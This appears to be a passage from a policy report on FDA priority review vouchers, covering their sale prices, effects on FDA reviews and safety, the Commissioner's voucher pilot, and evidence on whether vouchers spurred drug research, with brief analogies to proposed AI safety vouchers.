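The prices up to 2019 come from GAO. For later years, Fierce Pharma's *Rocket sells priority review voucher for $180M after Kresladi gene therapy approval* gives a standard price of around $100 million. The trade publication BioSpace also reported a sale at $21.2 million in June 2023, but that price is too far from the others to be a good guide to the market.

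Jazz announced its $200 million sale in January 2026, but BioSpace reported that the company had reached the deal the year before. Cyprium sold its voucher in February and Rocket in April. Denali got $195 million for a voucher it had earned with a drug for Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease (RTTNews, *Denali Monetizes FDA Voucher For $195M*). Ultragenyx agreed on October 8 to sell its voucher for $203 million to a buyer it did not name, according to secwatch.observer's summary of a company filing, *Ultragenyx to sell FDA rare pediatric disease PRV for $203M in cash* (2026). Egetis Therapeutics, a Swedish company, agreed to sell a voucher it had received on September 28.

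In the latest known sale, Scholar Rock signed an agreement on November 9 to sell a voucher to BioNTech, according to secwatch.observer's *Scholar Rock to sell PRV to BioNTech for $205M* (2026). Like the Ultragenyx and Egetis sales, it had to clear an antitrust waiting period before payment.

None of these prices is adjusted for inflation, so the 2026 prices are further below the 2015 peak than they look.

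### Why the price moved

BioMarin was the first company to sell a voucher, so neither side had an earlier price to refer to. Four months later, Knight sold its voucher for nearly twice as much. According to RAPS, Ridley and Régnier took the large differences between early sale prices as a sign that companies were unsure what a voucher should cost.

Scarcity probably explains the peak price of $350 million, which AbbVie paid United Therapeutics for a voucher in August 2015. The FDA had awarded only six vouchers by then, and GAO's records account for the other five. Novartis, Sanofi and Gilead had each used one, Janssen was keeping its own, and Sanofi had bought another in May that it would use in December. Similarly, PaxVax is the only company known to have sold a voucher in 2016, for $290 million.

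Then the pediatric program began to produce vouchers regularly. The FDA awarded six vouchers in 2017 and eight in 2018, and the price fell to $125–130 million, then to about $80 million. Gilead paid $125 million for a voucher in 2014, $290 million in 2016, $125 million in 2017 and $80.6 million in 2018.

Expected supply explains the prices that followed better than current supply does, since the price rose in 2024 even as the FDA awarded nine pediatric vouchers. Vouchers never expire, so when companies foresee a shortage, buyers buy early and holders wait for better offers. In August 2024, weeks before the pediatric program's scheduled end, a voucher sold for $158 million. After the program lapsed that December, prices stayed at $150 million or more and reached $200 million by the time of the Jazz deal.

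Fear of a shortage doesn't fully explain the price of vouchers, which stayed high after Congress renewed the program in February 2026. Rocket's sale in April, at $180 million, was a little below the sales before it, and BioCentury's *PRVs still pricey despite renewal* (2026) noted that the going rate remained above $150 million. That autumn, with almost three years of the program still to run, Ultragenyx, Egetis and Scholar Rock agreed prices between $190 million and $205 million.

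The FDA was also still issuing vouchers. Jensen (2026), in *Ultragenyx, after setbacks, nabs first gene therapy approval*, reported that Ultragenyx won a voucher in August, and four weeks later it won another, which it sold in October. So buyers must have become willing to pay more, presumably because more of them have valuable drugs approaching an FDA application.

It is difficult to confirm that voucher buyers expect large sales from the drugs they speed up, because many buyers stay anonymous, but BioNTech is a known buyer. Mark (2026), in *Money talks*, reprinted the company's statement that it will use the voucher for a drug in its late-stage cancer pipeline. trend's *BioNTech zahlt 205 Mio. Dollar für US-Zulassungsprüfung* (2026) reported that BioNTech is cutting costs severely to pay for its move from COVID-19 vaccines to cancer. A company in that position would be unlikely to spend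 $205 million on a faster review unless it expected large sales.

The FDA commissioner's pilot, one substitute for a tradable voucher, has also become less certain. *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice* (Barrie, 2026) reported in November that the agency had paused the pilot. If the pause lasts, some companies that had hoped for a place in it may buy a tradable voucher instead. The report came after the BioNTech deal, so it cannot explain the prices so far.

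### Why each new voucher lowers the price of the others

The price of a voucher depends on the marginal buyer, the one who would drop out first if the price rose. Suppose a voucher is worth $300 million, $200 million, $120 million and $70 million to four companies. If only one voucher is for sale, the company that values it most can get it by paying slightly more than $200 million, because the next bidder stops there. If three are for sale, one seller has to accept $120 million or less. The other buyers know this and won't pay much more, so all three vouchers sell for between $70 million and $120 million.

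The buyer that gains most from a voucher often pays far less than the voucher is worth to it. Gilead used its $290 million voucher on Biktarvy, an HIV drug that became one of the world's best-selling medicines. Getting Biktarvy to market four months earlier was probably worth several times that price.

Ridley and Régnier used US sales of drugs approved between 2007 and 2009 to calculate how quickly the price would fall as more vouchers were issued. They estimated that a voucher would be worth $234 million if it were the only one on the market, but only $39 million to $79 million if there were four, according to BioCentury's *Study warns against flooding Priority Review voucher market* (2016). Four vouchers at those prices would sell for $156 million to $316 million in total, so quadrupling the number of awards might not increase the total paid to developers.

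They urged Congress to be careful about adding programs. The Medicine Maker's *A vouch for caution* reported that legislators were then considering vouchers for generic drugs and for treatments for newborns. Congress created neither program but added the countermeasure program in December 2016.

Sale prices support their reasoning better than their numbers. The price fell as awards increased between 2015 and 2018, but with eight awards in 2018 it was still at least $80 million, more than they had predicted for four. The sales listed since 2024 were all for $150 million or more. Sales of drugs approved from 2007 to 2009 are a poor guide to the value of drugs that companies are submitting now. The number of awards also overstates the number of vouchers for sale. As of September 2019, GAO could find no announced sale for 14 of the 31 vouchers, mostly because large companies were keeping them.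 This reduces supply, but a company that keeps its own voucher also has less need to buy one.

The three programs also compete with one another. A voucher saves its buyer the same four months whether it was earned with a malaria drug or a treatment for a rare childhood disease. Each pediatric award therefore makes the tropical program slightly less attractive, even though Congress never changed the tropical reward. One researcher told GAO that letting the pediatric and countermeasure programs expire could raise the price of vouchers and strengthen the tropical program's incentive.

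The companies that GAO interviewed were less worried about lower prices. One said it did not care about resale value because it planned to use its vouchers itself. But two of the outside groups that GAO consulted thought lower prices would matter most to small companies, which usually sell their vouchers. AI safety vouchers would face the same problem, perhaps more severely. If only a handful of companies build frontier models, a few awards could leave no more buyers willing to pay a high price.

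A developer also has to guess the price many years ahead. Medicines Development for Global Health, the nonprofit behind moxidectin, had trouble persuading investors while a voucher's value was only theoretical. Its chief executive, Mark Sullivan, told Ridley that the argument over risk subsided only after two vouchers had been sold.

### How much of the price reaches the developer

The company that sells a voucher often has to share the money. Cyprium, which received $205 million, owed a fifth of it, about $41 million, to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Cyprium's drug treats Menkes disease, a genetic disorder of copper metabolism that usually kills untreated infants within three years. As Salgaller (2026) explains in *CRADA Leads to Sale of Rare Pediatric Disease PRV*, an NIH institute held the data and the permission to test the drug,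 and in 2017 it agreed to let Cyprium use both. Cyprium manufactured the drug for the trials at the institute and helped pay for the research. The public got back part of a reward for work it had helped to do, which did not happen with miltefosine.

Egetis will keep at most about $95 million from the $190 million sale of its voucher, because the former owners of RTTI, a company it acquired, are entitled to about half of the net proceeds. Jazz sold its voucher for $200 million and also keeps only half of the net proceeds. It obtained the drug that earned the voucher by buying the biotech firm Chimerix for $935 million in 2025. BioSpace could not establish who receives the other half.

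These payments don't necessarily weaken the incentive. Someone who sells a promising drug before approval can ask for a share of any future voucher, so in principle the reward reaches everyone who took a risk on the drug. But the company that decides whether to pay for the last and most expensive trials will count only its own share. Anyone who judged that company's incentive by a headline price of $190 million would overestimate it by a factor of two.

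For a small company the money can still be decisive. Scholar Rock earned $0.6 million from its newly approved drug in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $107 million overall. Its voucher will bring in enough to cover almost two quarters of losses at that rate. Rocket said that the $180 million from its voucher would help fund it into the second quarter of 2028, and that it would spend the money on gene therapies for heart disease. That research is valuable but unrelated to the rare immune disorder for which Rocket earned the voucher.

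A company deciding whether to begin a project must also allow for the chance of failure and the wait. If it expects a 10 percent chance of approval in eight years and discounts at 10 percent a year, a $200 million voucher adds only about $9 million to the project's value, or $4.5 million if the company will have to hand over half. For a company three years from approval with a 60 percent chance of success, the same voucher is worth about $90 million. On these assumptions, a voucher is worth about ten times as much to a company finishing a promising drug as to one starting to look for a drug.

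## What happens inside the FDA when a voucher is used

When a company pays $200 million for a voucher, the seller keeps the money. The FDA receives a fee of about $2.5 million for the faster review, and its reviewers have six months instead of ten to examine the company's drug.

### From the notice to the decision

The FDA learns from the holder's 90-day notice which drug's review a voucher will speed up. The holder of a pediatric voucher pays the fee with this notice, while holders of the other two kinds pay when they submit the application. One company pointed out to GAO that a pediatric voucher holder can lose the fee by giving notice and then never applying. The FDA replied that only Congress could change the rule.

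The FDA sets the fee for using a voucher every year. The law ties the fee for tropical disease and countermeasure vouchers to the average cost of a priority review in the previous year, and the fee for pediatric vouchers to the difference between the average costs of a priority and a standard review. The pediatric formula is closer to the extra cost of a faster review, since every sponsor also pays the ordinary application fee, which was about $2.6 million in fiscal year 2019. Between 2011 and 2019 the voucher fee ranged from $2.33 million to $5.28 million.

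Once the application arrives, FDA staff have 60 days to check that nothing essential is missing. If the drug contains a new active ingredient, the six-month priority review begins only after that check, so the company waits about eight months from submission, compared with about twelve for a standard review. The reviewers apply the usual standard of evidence.

The first drug reviewed this way was canakinumab, a gout treatment for which Novartis redeemed its malaria voucher in 2011. Novartis already sold the drug as Ilaris for a group of rare inflammatory disorders, and gout would have been a far larger market. But a panel of outside experts who advise the FDA voted against approval, largely because of the risk of serious infections. The agency rejected the application that August, about four months earlier than it would have under a standard review, and asked for more evidence. It approved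 canakinumab for gout in 2023, but only for patients who could not rely on the standard treatments.

One rejection shows that reviewers could still refuse a drug whose maker had used a voucher, but it can't prove that they are equally careful in every hurried review.

### Finding the reviewers

Reviewing a drug under a redeemed voucher takes as much staff time as an ordinary priority review, even though the FDA may not consider the drug medically important. In March 2016, agency officials told GAO that they had seen "no evidence that the program is effective" and did not want Congress to renew the pediatric program when it expired that October (Brennan, 2016, *FDA Calls for End to Priority Review Vouchers*). They said vouchers interfered with the agency's ability to set its own public health priorities and strained its resources.

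Their most practical complaint was about staffing. The FDA organizes its reviewers by therapeutic area, and it said it could not move them between divisions whenever a company used a voucher. It could not hire in advance either, because it could not predict which division would need more reviewers. The agency later told GAO that even 90 days' notice may be too short to ensure the right specialists are available.

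One researcher GAO interviewed was unpersuaded by this argument because the FDA never knows how many applications will arrive in any field or how many will deserve priority review. That is true, but an ordinary surge of priority applications at least consists of drugs the agency wants to review quickly.

According to FDA figures in GAO's report, voucher redemptions made up less than 1 percent of the agency's reviews in every year from fiscal 2011 to 2018. Those reviews include applications to use existing drugs in new ways. Among priority reviews alone, the share over the whole period was 1.4 percent. But the work was spread unevenly across divisions, since a single division reviews HIV drugs, which accounted for five of the first 16 redemptions.

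The load has probably grown since then. Between GAO's count in September 2019 and April 2026, the three programs awarded roughly ten vouchers a year. If companies redeem them at the same rate, the FDA now receives about ten applications with vouchers a year, up from between three and six in the late 2010s. That would be a noticeable part of the agency's work, since it approved 50 new drugs in 2024, 28 of them after a priority review, according to Brookings' *FDA's new Commissioner's National Priority Voucher has lofty goals*.

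Companies paid almost $44 million in fees for the first 16 redemptions, or about $2.75 million each. The FDA does not track what it spends on the voucher programs, so it is unknown whether the fees covered the cost. Some people GAO interviewed thought the fee answered the agency's complaint, since it is meant to pay for the additional work. The FDA replied that the money does not let it quickly hire people with the right expertise. More than 11 of its offices also do work for the programs that has little to do with any one redemption. They write guidance, decide which tropical diseases to add to the list, process requests for pediatric designation, and answer questions from investors and lawyers.

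By April 2019 the FDA had stopped opposing renewal. Officials told GAO that the agency had no position on extending the pediatric and countermeasure programs, but they repeated most of their earlier concerns about workload.

### Do deadlines make drugs less safe?

Reviewers who are short of time might approve drugs they should have rejected or labeled more cautiously, which is a more serious concern than workload. The best-known evidence is about the deadlines that apply to all new drugs.

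In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies for reviews, and in return the agency agreed to decide faster. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. No law requires the FDA to meet its deadlines, but Congress considers the agency's record when deciding whether to renew the fees. In 2008 those fees paid for about half of what the agency spent on reviewing new drugs.

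Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at any other time. If deadline pressure leads reviewers to overlook things, drugs approved just before a deadline should have more safety problems later. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it left the market for safety reasons or if the FDA later required a "black box" warning, its most serious kind.

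KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* describes a study of 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004. Of the 97 that the FDA approved just before a deadline, 14 percent later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3 percent of the other 216.

The FDA disputed the result. Janet Woodcock, who directed its drug evaluation, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. A spokesperson said the head of new drug reviews had authorized managers earlier that year to miss a deadline if necessary. The agency also said the study's approval times did not match its own records, and some of the study's times did turn out to be wrong.

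Carpenter published corrected figures in July. He admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA had also missed many, and he put his raw data online, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the new figures, 15 percent of 88 last-minute approvals had a severe problem, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs, which reduced the gap from more than fourfold to threefold. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few more corrections could change the ratio a lot, though it would take many to eliminate the gap.

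It is less clear what caused the gap. A drug with a confusing safety record takes longer to review, so it is more likely to still be under review when the deadline approaches. It is also more likely to cause harm later, however much time the reviewer has. This may not explain the whole gap, because the comparison group includes drugs that the FDA approved after their deadlines, many of which were presumably difficult cases too. But Carpenter acknowledged that the data could not show whether the FDA had rushed any particular decision. He thought Congress should rely less on deadlines and pay for many more reviewers.

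A later study, *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, analyzed drugs for rare diseases that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2018. In a simple comparison, drugs that had received priority review were more likely to have safety problems after approval. When the analysis accounted for other characteristics, the two that stood out were long-term use and a boxed warning at approval. This suggests that the FDA gives priority review to riskier drugs, and it offers little evidence that faster review itself causes safety problems.

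None of this evidence tests vouchers directly. The data in the 2008 study end years before anyone redeemed one, and the 16 redemptions up to 2019 would be too few for a similar comparison. At a 5 percent rate, about one of those drugs would have a severe safety problem, and at 15 percent two or three would, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

The studies suggest that the danger would come from the shorter deadline, since a voucher moves a drug's review deadline four months earlier. If reviewers make more mistakes when time is short, a voucher increases that risk unless the FDA assigns enough extra staff, which the agency told GAO it can't always do. Patients also have less to gain than from an ordinary priority review, because a drug that needs a voucher is usually not a significant improvement on existing treatments.

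### The Commissioner's voucher

In June 2025, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, the pilot that would cut review times much further. It was for drugs that serve one of five goals: responding to a public health crisis, introducing innovative treatments, meeting large unmet medical needs, moving drug manufacturing to the United States, or making drugs more affordable. The table compares it with the tradable vouchers.

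| | Tradable vouchers | Commissioner's voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Three acts of Congress | An FDA announcement |
| How a company gets one | By winning approval for a qualifying drug | By selection, at officials' discretion |
| Can the holder sell it? | Yes | No |
| Goal for a decision | 6 months | 1 to 2 months |
| Volume | 16 redemptions in fiscal years 2011–2019 | 22 awards between October 2025 and May 2026 |

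A company could apply with a 350-word statement, and officials then held private talks with the applicants they preferred. Brookings pointed out that this encouraged companies to make generous promises about prices and factories, even though the program had no way to enforce them. A company could receive a voucher for a manufacturing plan alone and then had two years to use it on a drug that fit the program's goals. Small companies were at a disadvantage because they rarely have factories to move or a range of drugs to discount.

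Makary initially planned to award at most five vouchers in the first year, but the FDA awarded nine on the first day, October 16, 2025, and had awarded 18 by January. By then officials had begun offering them to companies that had not applied. Reviewers learned of one such offer from the company, GlaxoSmithKline, according to *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026), an Associated Press investigation based on interviews with seven current or recent staff members.

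The White House also used the program in its negotiations over drug prices. When Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk agreed to charge less for their obesity drugs, FDA staff had to rush to vet vouchers for both companies before President Trump's news conference.

FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* states that the usual legal requirements for approval apply, that review teams reach their own recommendations, and that the ordinary drug or vaccine center makes the final decision after a discussion with senior officials. But Perrone's sources said that a committee of senior leaders approved drugs by vote, and that the scientists who had reviewed the data did not get a vote.

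George Tidmarsh, the head of the drug center, declined to sign the approvals because he had doubts about whether the program was legal. After he resigned over an unrelated matter, the task would have passed to Sara Brenner, the agency's principal deputy commissioner, but she looked into the legal question and also declined. A deputy chief medical officer then took on the task.

Under the shorter timetable, Lilly expected a decision on its obesity pill within two months, which left no room for the 60-day check that the FDA has carried out for more than 30 years. Lilly asked the FDA to do the check in one week, and they settled on two. One person involved said that data on the drug's chemistry appeared to be missing, and that a senior official told reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. The FDA later approved the pill, but the approval doesn't settle whether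 any missing data mattered.

Despite the pressure, the agency delayed two reviews in January 2026, partly over safety concerns that included a patient's death. RAPS's *This week at FDA* identified the drugs as Tzield, Sanofi's diabetes treatment, and bitopertin, Disc Medicine's treatment for a rare blood disease.

The FDA rejected bitopertin. It agreed that the drug had met its main goal in a well-run trial of 75 patients, but the trial had measured a surrogate endpoint, a biological marker that stands in for how patients feel or function (Fierce Biotech, *FDA rejects Disc's rare disease drug despite commissioner's voucher*). The decision took four months, and BioSpace's *Disc's FDA Rejection Raises Questions About Commissioner's Vouchers* noted that the agency had known about the problem when it awarded the voucher. The canakinumab and bitopertin decisions show that reviewers could still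 reject drugs with vouchers. The bitopertin decision also suggests that the officials who awarded vouchers had not looked closely at the evidence for the drugs they chose.

Four months is about what Brookings had predicted. Companies had to submit large parts of their applications 60 days early, and the FDA could extend a review whenever it needed to, so a realistic total was 120 to 150 days. Many of the chosen drugs would have qualified for a six-month priority review anyway, so the typical gain was only one or two months. Brookings expected the main harm to be to other companies' drugs, as the agency moved staff to the high-profile reviews.

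Some patients did benefit. By November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs, several of them eight months or more ahead of the usual schedule, according to McGovern. They include the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss and the first pill to lower cholesterol by blocking PCSK9, the protein that alirocumab targets.

Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA office that reviews new drugs, nevertheless called the one-to-two-month timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers," as RAPS's *DIA* reported. Richard Pazdur, who briefly led the drug center, argued that the agency should first work out which parts of a review it could do more efficiently (Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA drug chief warns about focus on speed in voucher plan*). Dan Troy, the FDA's chief lawyer under President George W. Bush, defended the program's legality, telling Perrone that the law gives a commissioner wide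 discretion over how to organize reviews. But he warned that the program might not last, because a later administration could undo anything that existed only as a press release.

The pilot faltered sooner than that, after Makary resigned in May 2026. According to a Reuters report from that November, summarized in *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026), the committee of senior officials had stopped working, companies could still apply but their applications did not advance, and career scientists had taken back control of the timetable for the nine drugs still under review. The health department denies that the FDA has shelved the pilot and says the agency is using comments from a June public hearing to improve it.

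The health secretary named Brenner acting FDA commissioner on November 30 (Gardner 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). If the Associated Press account is right, the program's future depends partly on an official who refused to sign its approvals.

### Which features protected the review

The FDA promised the same standard of evidence under both kinds of voucher, so the promise alone can't explain why one caused so much more trouble. Reviewers also need enough time to apply the standard and the authority to refuse. A tradable voucher puts a drug on the six-month timetable that the FDA already uses for more than half of the new drugs it approves, and the staff know how to meet it. The initial 60-day check stays in place. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who studies drug regulation, told Perrone that reviews of one to two months had no scientific precedent.

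The FDA must award a tradable voucher to any company that qualifies, so officials can't use the vouchers as leverage, and a company can't improve its chances of getting one by pleasing the White House. Under the Commissioner's program, by contrast, the people who selected a drug for special treatment also sat on the committee that voted on its approval. If a government let officials choose who receives AI safety vouchers, its testers would face the same political pressure.

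The low number of redemptions is a weaker safeguard. Few vouchers have been redeemed because a company has to get a drug approved to earn one, which takes years, whereas an official can award nine in a day. But no law caps the number of redemptions, and it has been rising as the pediatric program has grown.

Allowing companies to sell vouchers does not seem to have weakened the FDA's reviews. The FDA banned sales of the Commissioner's voucher to keep less worthy drugs out, but that program still had far more trouble with its reviews than the programs that allow sales. Allowing sales does mean that reviewers spend time on drugs that don't deserve priority.

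This comparison has limits. About a fifth of the drug center's staff left in the year before January 2026, so some problems with the Commissioner's program would probably have arisen under any design. The most damaging details also come from anonymous employees, but the legal doubts rest on the public fact that Congress never passed a law creating the program. The pediatric program has survived repeated lapses because Congress kept renewing it, while the Commissioner's program stopped making awards as soon as Makary left.

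## Whether vouchers produced more research

Congress wanted vouchers to pay for research that companies would otherwise have skipped. A program's additionality is the share of rewarded work that would not have happened without the voucher. Researchers can't observe this directly, because they can't see what a company that earned a voucher would have done without one. They estimate it by comparing the years before and after a program began, or diseases that qualify with diseases that don't.

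A voucher could lead a company to start a project, or to continue one it would have dropped. The second effect is more likely, because a voucher is worth roughly ten times as much to a company finishing a promising drug as to one starting out. Most of the studies cover years when vouchers sold for around $100 million. At that price, a voucher would add only about $4.5 million to the value of an early project, which won't persuade many companies to take on clinical trials costing hundreds of millions. If vouchers work, they should mostly affect which drugs companies finish, so a count of new projects could miss most of the effect.

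### Tropical diseases before and after 2007

*Association of the Priority Review Voucher With Neglected Tropical Disease* (Jain, Hwang and colleagues, 2017) used a commercial database to count the new drugs and vaccines for neglected tropical diseases that entered phase I trials, the first tests in people. Gosnell and colleagues report its finding that 32 products entered phase I between 2000 and 2007 and 34 between 2008 and 2014, while the number of phase I trials for all diseases rose from 1,704 to 2,302. The share for neglected tropical diseases therefore fell from 1.9 percent to 1.5 percent.

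The first period is a year longer than the second, so comparing the totals makes vouchers look slightly worse than they should. The number of tropical disease products entering trials rose from 4 a year to nearly 5, or by about a fifth. But the rate for all diseases rose by more than half. If tropical diseases had kept their share, about 43 of these products would have entered trials after 2007 instead of 34.

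That shortfall doesn't prove that vouchers failed. Companies may have expanded their work on other diseases for reasons unrelated to malaria, and tropical research might have grown even less without the program. The study also ends too early to be a fair test. BioMarin sold the first voucher in July 2014, so for almost all of the second period companies could only guess what a voucher would sell for. GAO also pointed out that Jain and colleagues did not examine whether vouchers moved drugs already in development into later trials.

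Kerr, Henry and Miller (2018), all FDA employees, reached a more favorable result in *Is the priority review voucher program stimulating new drug development*. They used a database that follows projects from laboratory and animal work onwards, and counted 523 that began after Congress created the program. For diseases with more than 10 million cases a year, new projects rose from an average of 21 a year in 2000–2006 to 53 a year in 2007–2016. For less common diseases, the average rose from 2 to 12. These averages imply about 650 projects over the ten years, well above the 523 counted, perhaps because some projects target several diseases.

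Malaria and tuberculosis accounted for 347 of the 523 projects, and 445 of the 523 had either failed or not yet reached human trials. New projects for other infectious diseases also jumped in 2007 and stayed at the higher level, which suggests that something besides vouchers was encouraging the whole field.

Kerr and colleagues used a regression to separate the voucher's effect from that general rise. It gave a positive and statistically significant result for the less common tropical diseases, but only a marginal one for malaria and tuberculosis. This is roughly what one would expect if vouchers had an effect, since they should matter most for drugs with the fewest other sources of money. But the less common diseases started from two projects a year, so a handful of new ones makes a large percentage increase. The researchers also wrote that they were not completely confident in how they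 had set up the regression.

Researchers noticed that new projects surged in 2009, when the FDA awarded the first voucher, and in 2016, the year after several vouchers sold for hundreds of millions of dollars. A third surge, in 2013, matched no event in the program's history, and the researchers suggested that the WHO or the Gates Foundation might have caused it. If so, donors could have contributed to the other surges too.

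Gosnell and colleagues estimated that the Gates Foundation provided about 5 percent of the research spending on 13 eligible products from 2007 to 2021. A contribution of that size could hardly explain why the number of projects more than doubled. However, the spending data begin in 2007, so they can't show whether donors increased their funding just as the voucher program started.

GAO's 2020 review concluded that the few existing studies had found "little or no effect on drug development." It identified four studies that analyzed data on the question. The paper by Kerr and colleagues is not one of them, although it came out during the period GAO searched.

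### Comparing diseases and registries

*The Impact of the Priority Review Voucher on Research and Development* (Aerts, Barrenho and colleagues, 2022) is the most careful study of the tropical program. It covers 13,803 phase II and III trials that began between 2005 and 2019. These trials test whether a drug works, so the study looked closer to the stage where vouchers ought to matter. The researchers read the rules to mean that a product can earn a voucher only if its sponsor registers such trials in the US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. The voucher should therefore increase the number of trials for eligible diseases in that registry, but have no effect on trials for other diseases or in other countries' registries.

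The researchers used a method called triple difference, which is easier to follow with made-up numbers. Suppose that after 2007, trials in the US registry rose by 40 percent for eligible diseases and 20 percent for diseases that can never qualify. Some of the growth would have happened without the voucher, so the researchers subtract the second rise from the first, which leaves 20 percentage points. But tropical research may have been growing faster than other research worldwide, for instance because charities were spending more on it. So the researchers make the same subtraction in the foreign registries. If trials there rose by 30 percent for eligible diseases and 15 percent for the others, the difference is 15 points. Subtracting that from the 20 points leaves 5 points as the estimated effect of the voucher.

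Aerts and colleagues chose heart disease, stroke, diabetes and lung cancer to represent diseases that can never qualify for a voucher. The US registry held 7,308 of the trials, 1,029 of them for eligible diseases, and the foreign registries held 6,495, 704 of them for eligible diseases. The estimated effect was positive, at 0.41, with a standard error of 0.40 and a p-value of 0.31. If vouchers had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about three times in ten. Aerts and colleagues concluded that the voucher did not seem to be a strong enough incentive to make companies take on risky research.

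The numbers don't support so firm a conclusion, because the study could easily have missed a modest effect. With a standard error of 0.40, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.4 and 1.2. The paper doesn't spell out the unit, and there are two ways to read it:

| | If 0.41 is extra trials per disease per year | If 0.41 is the model's raw coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated change in trials | 14% increase | 51% increase |
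| Plausible range | 13% decrease to 41% increase | 31% decrease to more than a tripling |
| Smallest increase the study had a good (80%) chance of detecting | About 39% | About a tripling |

The first column assumes that each eligible disease had about three trials a year in the US registry, the average for 1,029 trials over 15 years and roughly two dozen diseases. On that reading, the study would usually have found no significant effect even if vouchers had raised the number of trials by a fifth. On the other reading, it would have missed even a doubling more than half the time.

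Several features of the data make an effect harder to detect. Most of the diseases have only two years of trial data from before the program, because registration was patchy until 2005. Aerts and colleagues could not exclude trials of drugs that can't earn a voucher because the FDA had already approved their ingredients, or separate company trials from those run by universities and nonprofits. Both problems dilute any response from companies. The study also controlled for the FDA's fee for using a voucher. In its data that fee is above zero only for eligible diseases in the US registry from 2011 onwards, so it overlaps heavily with the voucher, and controlling for it may hide some of the voucher's effect.

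The paper also estimates the effect separately for each two-year block after a disease became eligible, to check whether it took years to appear. The first two estimates were positive and three of the next four were negative, the opposite of a slow build-up, but none of the six was distinguishable from zero. The p-values for the three negative estimates are greater than 1, which is impossible, probably because the formula failed to account for the minus sign. The main result doesn't depend on these p-values.

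### Rare pediatric diseases

The pediatric program offers a better comparison group, since drugs for rare adult diseases face similar problems but can't earn its vouchers. *Impact Of The Priority Review Voucher Program On Drug Development* (Hwang, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of drug before and after Congress created the program in 2012. It found no change in the rate at which new pediatric drugs started or completed clinical testing, but they became significantly more likely to advance from phase I to phase II. *Rare Pediatric PRV Program Not Linked to Uptick in New Drugs* (Brennan, 2019) reported that Hwang's group did not see the same difference at later stages. Gosnell and colleagues interpret the result for the step from phase II to phase III as weaker evidence of an effect, significant only at about the 90 percent level.

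This is the best statistical evidence that vouchers change what companies do, and it fits the idea that they help projects continue more than they help them start. It is a little surprising that the change came just after phase I, since a voucher is worth more to a company with a drug in phase III. One possible explanation is that small companies raise money for one trial at a time, and the prospect of a voucher helps them persuade investors after phase I, when they have few results to show. The change could also be due to chance, since the group tested several outcomes and found a clear change in only one.

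Mease, Miller and colleagues work at the FDA, so for *Analysis of the first ten years* (2024) they had access to records that outsiders can't see. The FDA does not publish the names of drugs it designates as treatments for rare pediatric diseases. It granted 569 such designations between 2013 and 2022, for 245 diseases, and awarded 38 vouchers.

Of the 569 designations, 241 date from 2020. The program was due to start closing that September, and only drugs with a designation would have remained eligible. In the other nine years the FDA granted about 36 a year. There was no rush when the program came close to ending in 2016, because the law at that time set no deadline for designation. The 2020 rush shows that companies valued the chance of a voucher enough to apply, but it is weak evidence of new research, since a company must already have a drug and some data to apply. The supporting data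 came from animal experiments in more than half the cases and from the company's own clinical trials in only about a fifth. Mease and colleagues said they could not determine whether the program caused any of this work.

The National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD), an alliance of patient groups, argued for the program when it last came up for renewal. NORD's *Impact of the Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program* (2024) counted 53 vouchers for drugs against 39 diseases, only three of which had any FDA-approved treatment before 2012. Cure SMA, a charity for people with spinal muscular atrophy, said the disease had gone from no treatments to three while its death rate fell by about two-thirds, and it had "no doubt" that vouchers and similar policies had contributed.

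NORD offers no comparison group, so its figures can't separate the voucher's effect from the effects of gene therapy, the orphan drug tax credit or the high prices that insurers pay. It also presented the growth in designations since 2019 as a sign of more approvals to come, although much of that growth came from a rush to beat the deadline.

NORD was right that GAO could not have seen the program's full effect in 2019, because a treatment for a rare disease takes more than ten years to develop on average. But that also undercuts NORD's own count. Most of the drugs approved before 2022 would already have been in development when Congress created the program, and the FDA awarded 38 of the 53 vouchers by the end of 2022. Those vouchers may have helped companies finish the drugs, but they can't have prompted many companies to start developing them.

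### Did the pediatric drugs need a reward?

*Clinical Benefit and Revenues of Drugs* (Liu and Kesselheim, 2024) examines how much the drugs earned, since a company needs no extra incentive to develop a drug that will make a large profit anyway. Between 2017 and 2023, 36 drugs received a pediatric voucher. The median list price was $788,705 a year. *Drugs in rare pediatric disease priority review voucher program have similar revenue* (Craven, 2024) groups the drugs by how much they helped patients, according to bodies that assess new treatments.

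| Average worldwide revenue ($ million) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drugs with revenue data | 363 (26 drugs) | 621 (22 drugs) | 850 (19 drugs) |
| Drugs with high benefit | 759 | 1,219 | 1,576 |
| Drugs with low benefit | 243 | 232 | 234 |

Liu and Kesselheim concluded that the voucher "may not be necessary" to encourage drug development for these diseases. That is persuasive for the most effective drugs, because a company whose drug earns $1.5 billion in its third year would probably have developed it without the prospect of another $100 million.

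The averages make the typical drug look more successful than it was. The $850 million figure covers only 19 of the 36 drugs, and a few very large sellers raise it. The median drug's US sales totaled $746 million over its first three years, or about $250 million a year. Companies also don't know a drug's revenue when they decide whether to run a trial. They have to weigh the chance that it will fail or sell poorly, and this sample contains only drugs that succeeded. To find out what vouchers added, one would need to know which projects companies almost abandoned, and sales figures don't show that.

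The drugs with low benefit earned less, so a voucher would have made more difference to their developers, but the public has the least reason to subsidize those drugs.

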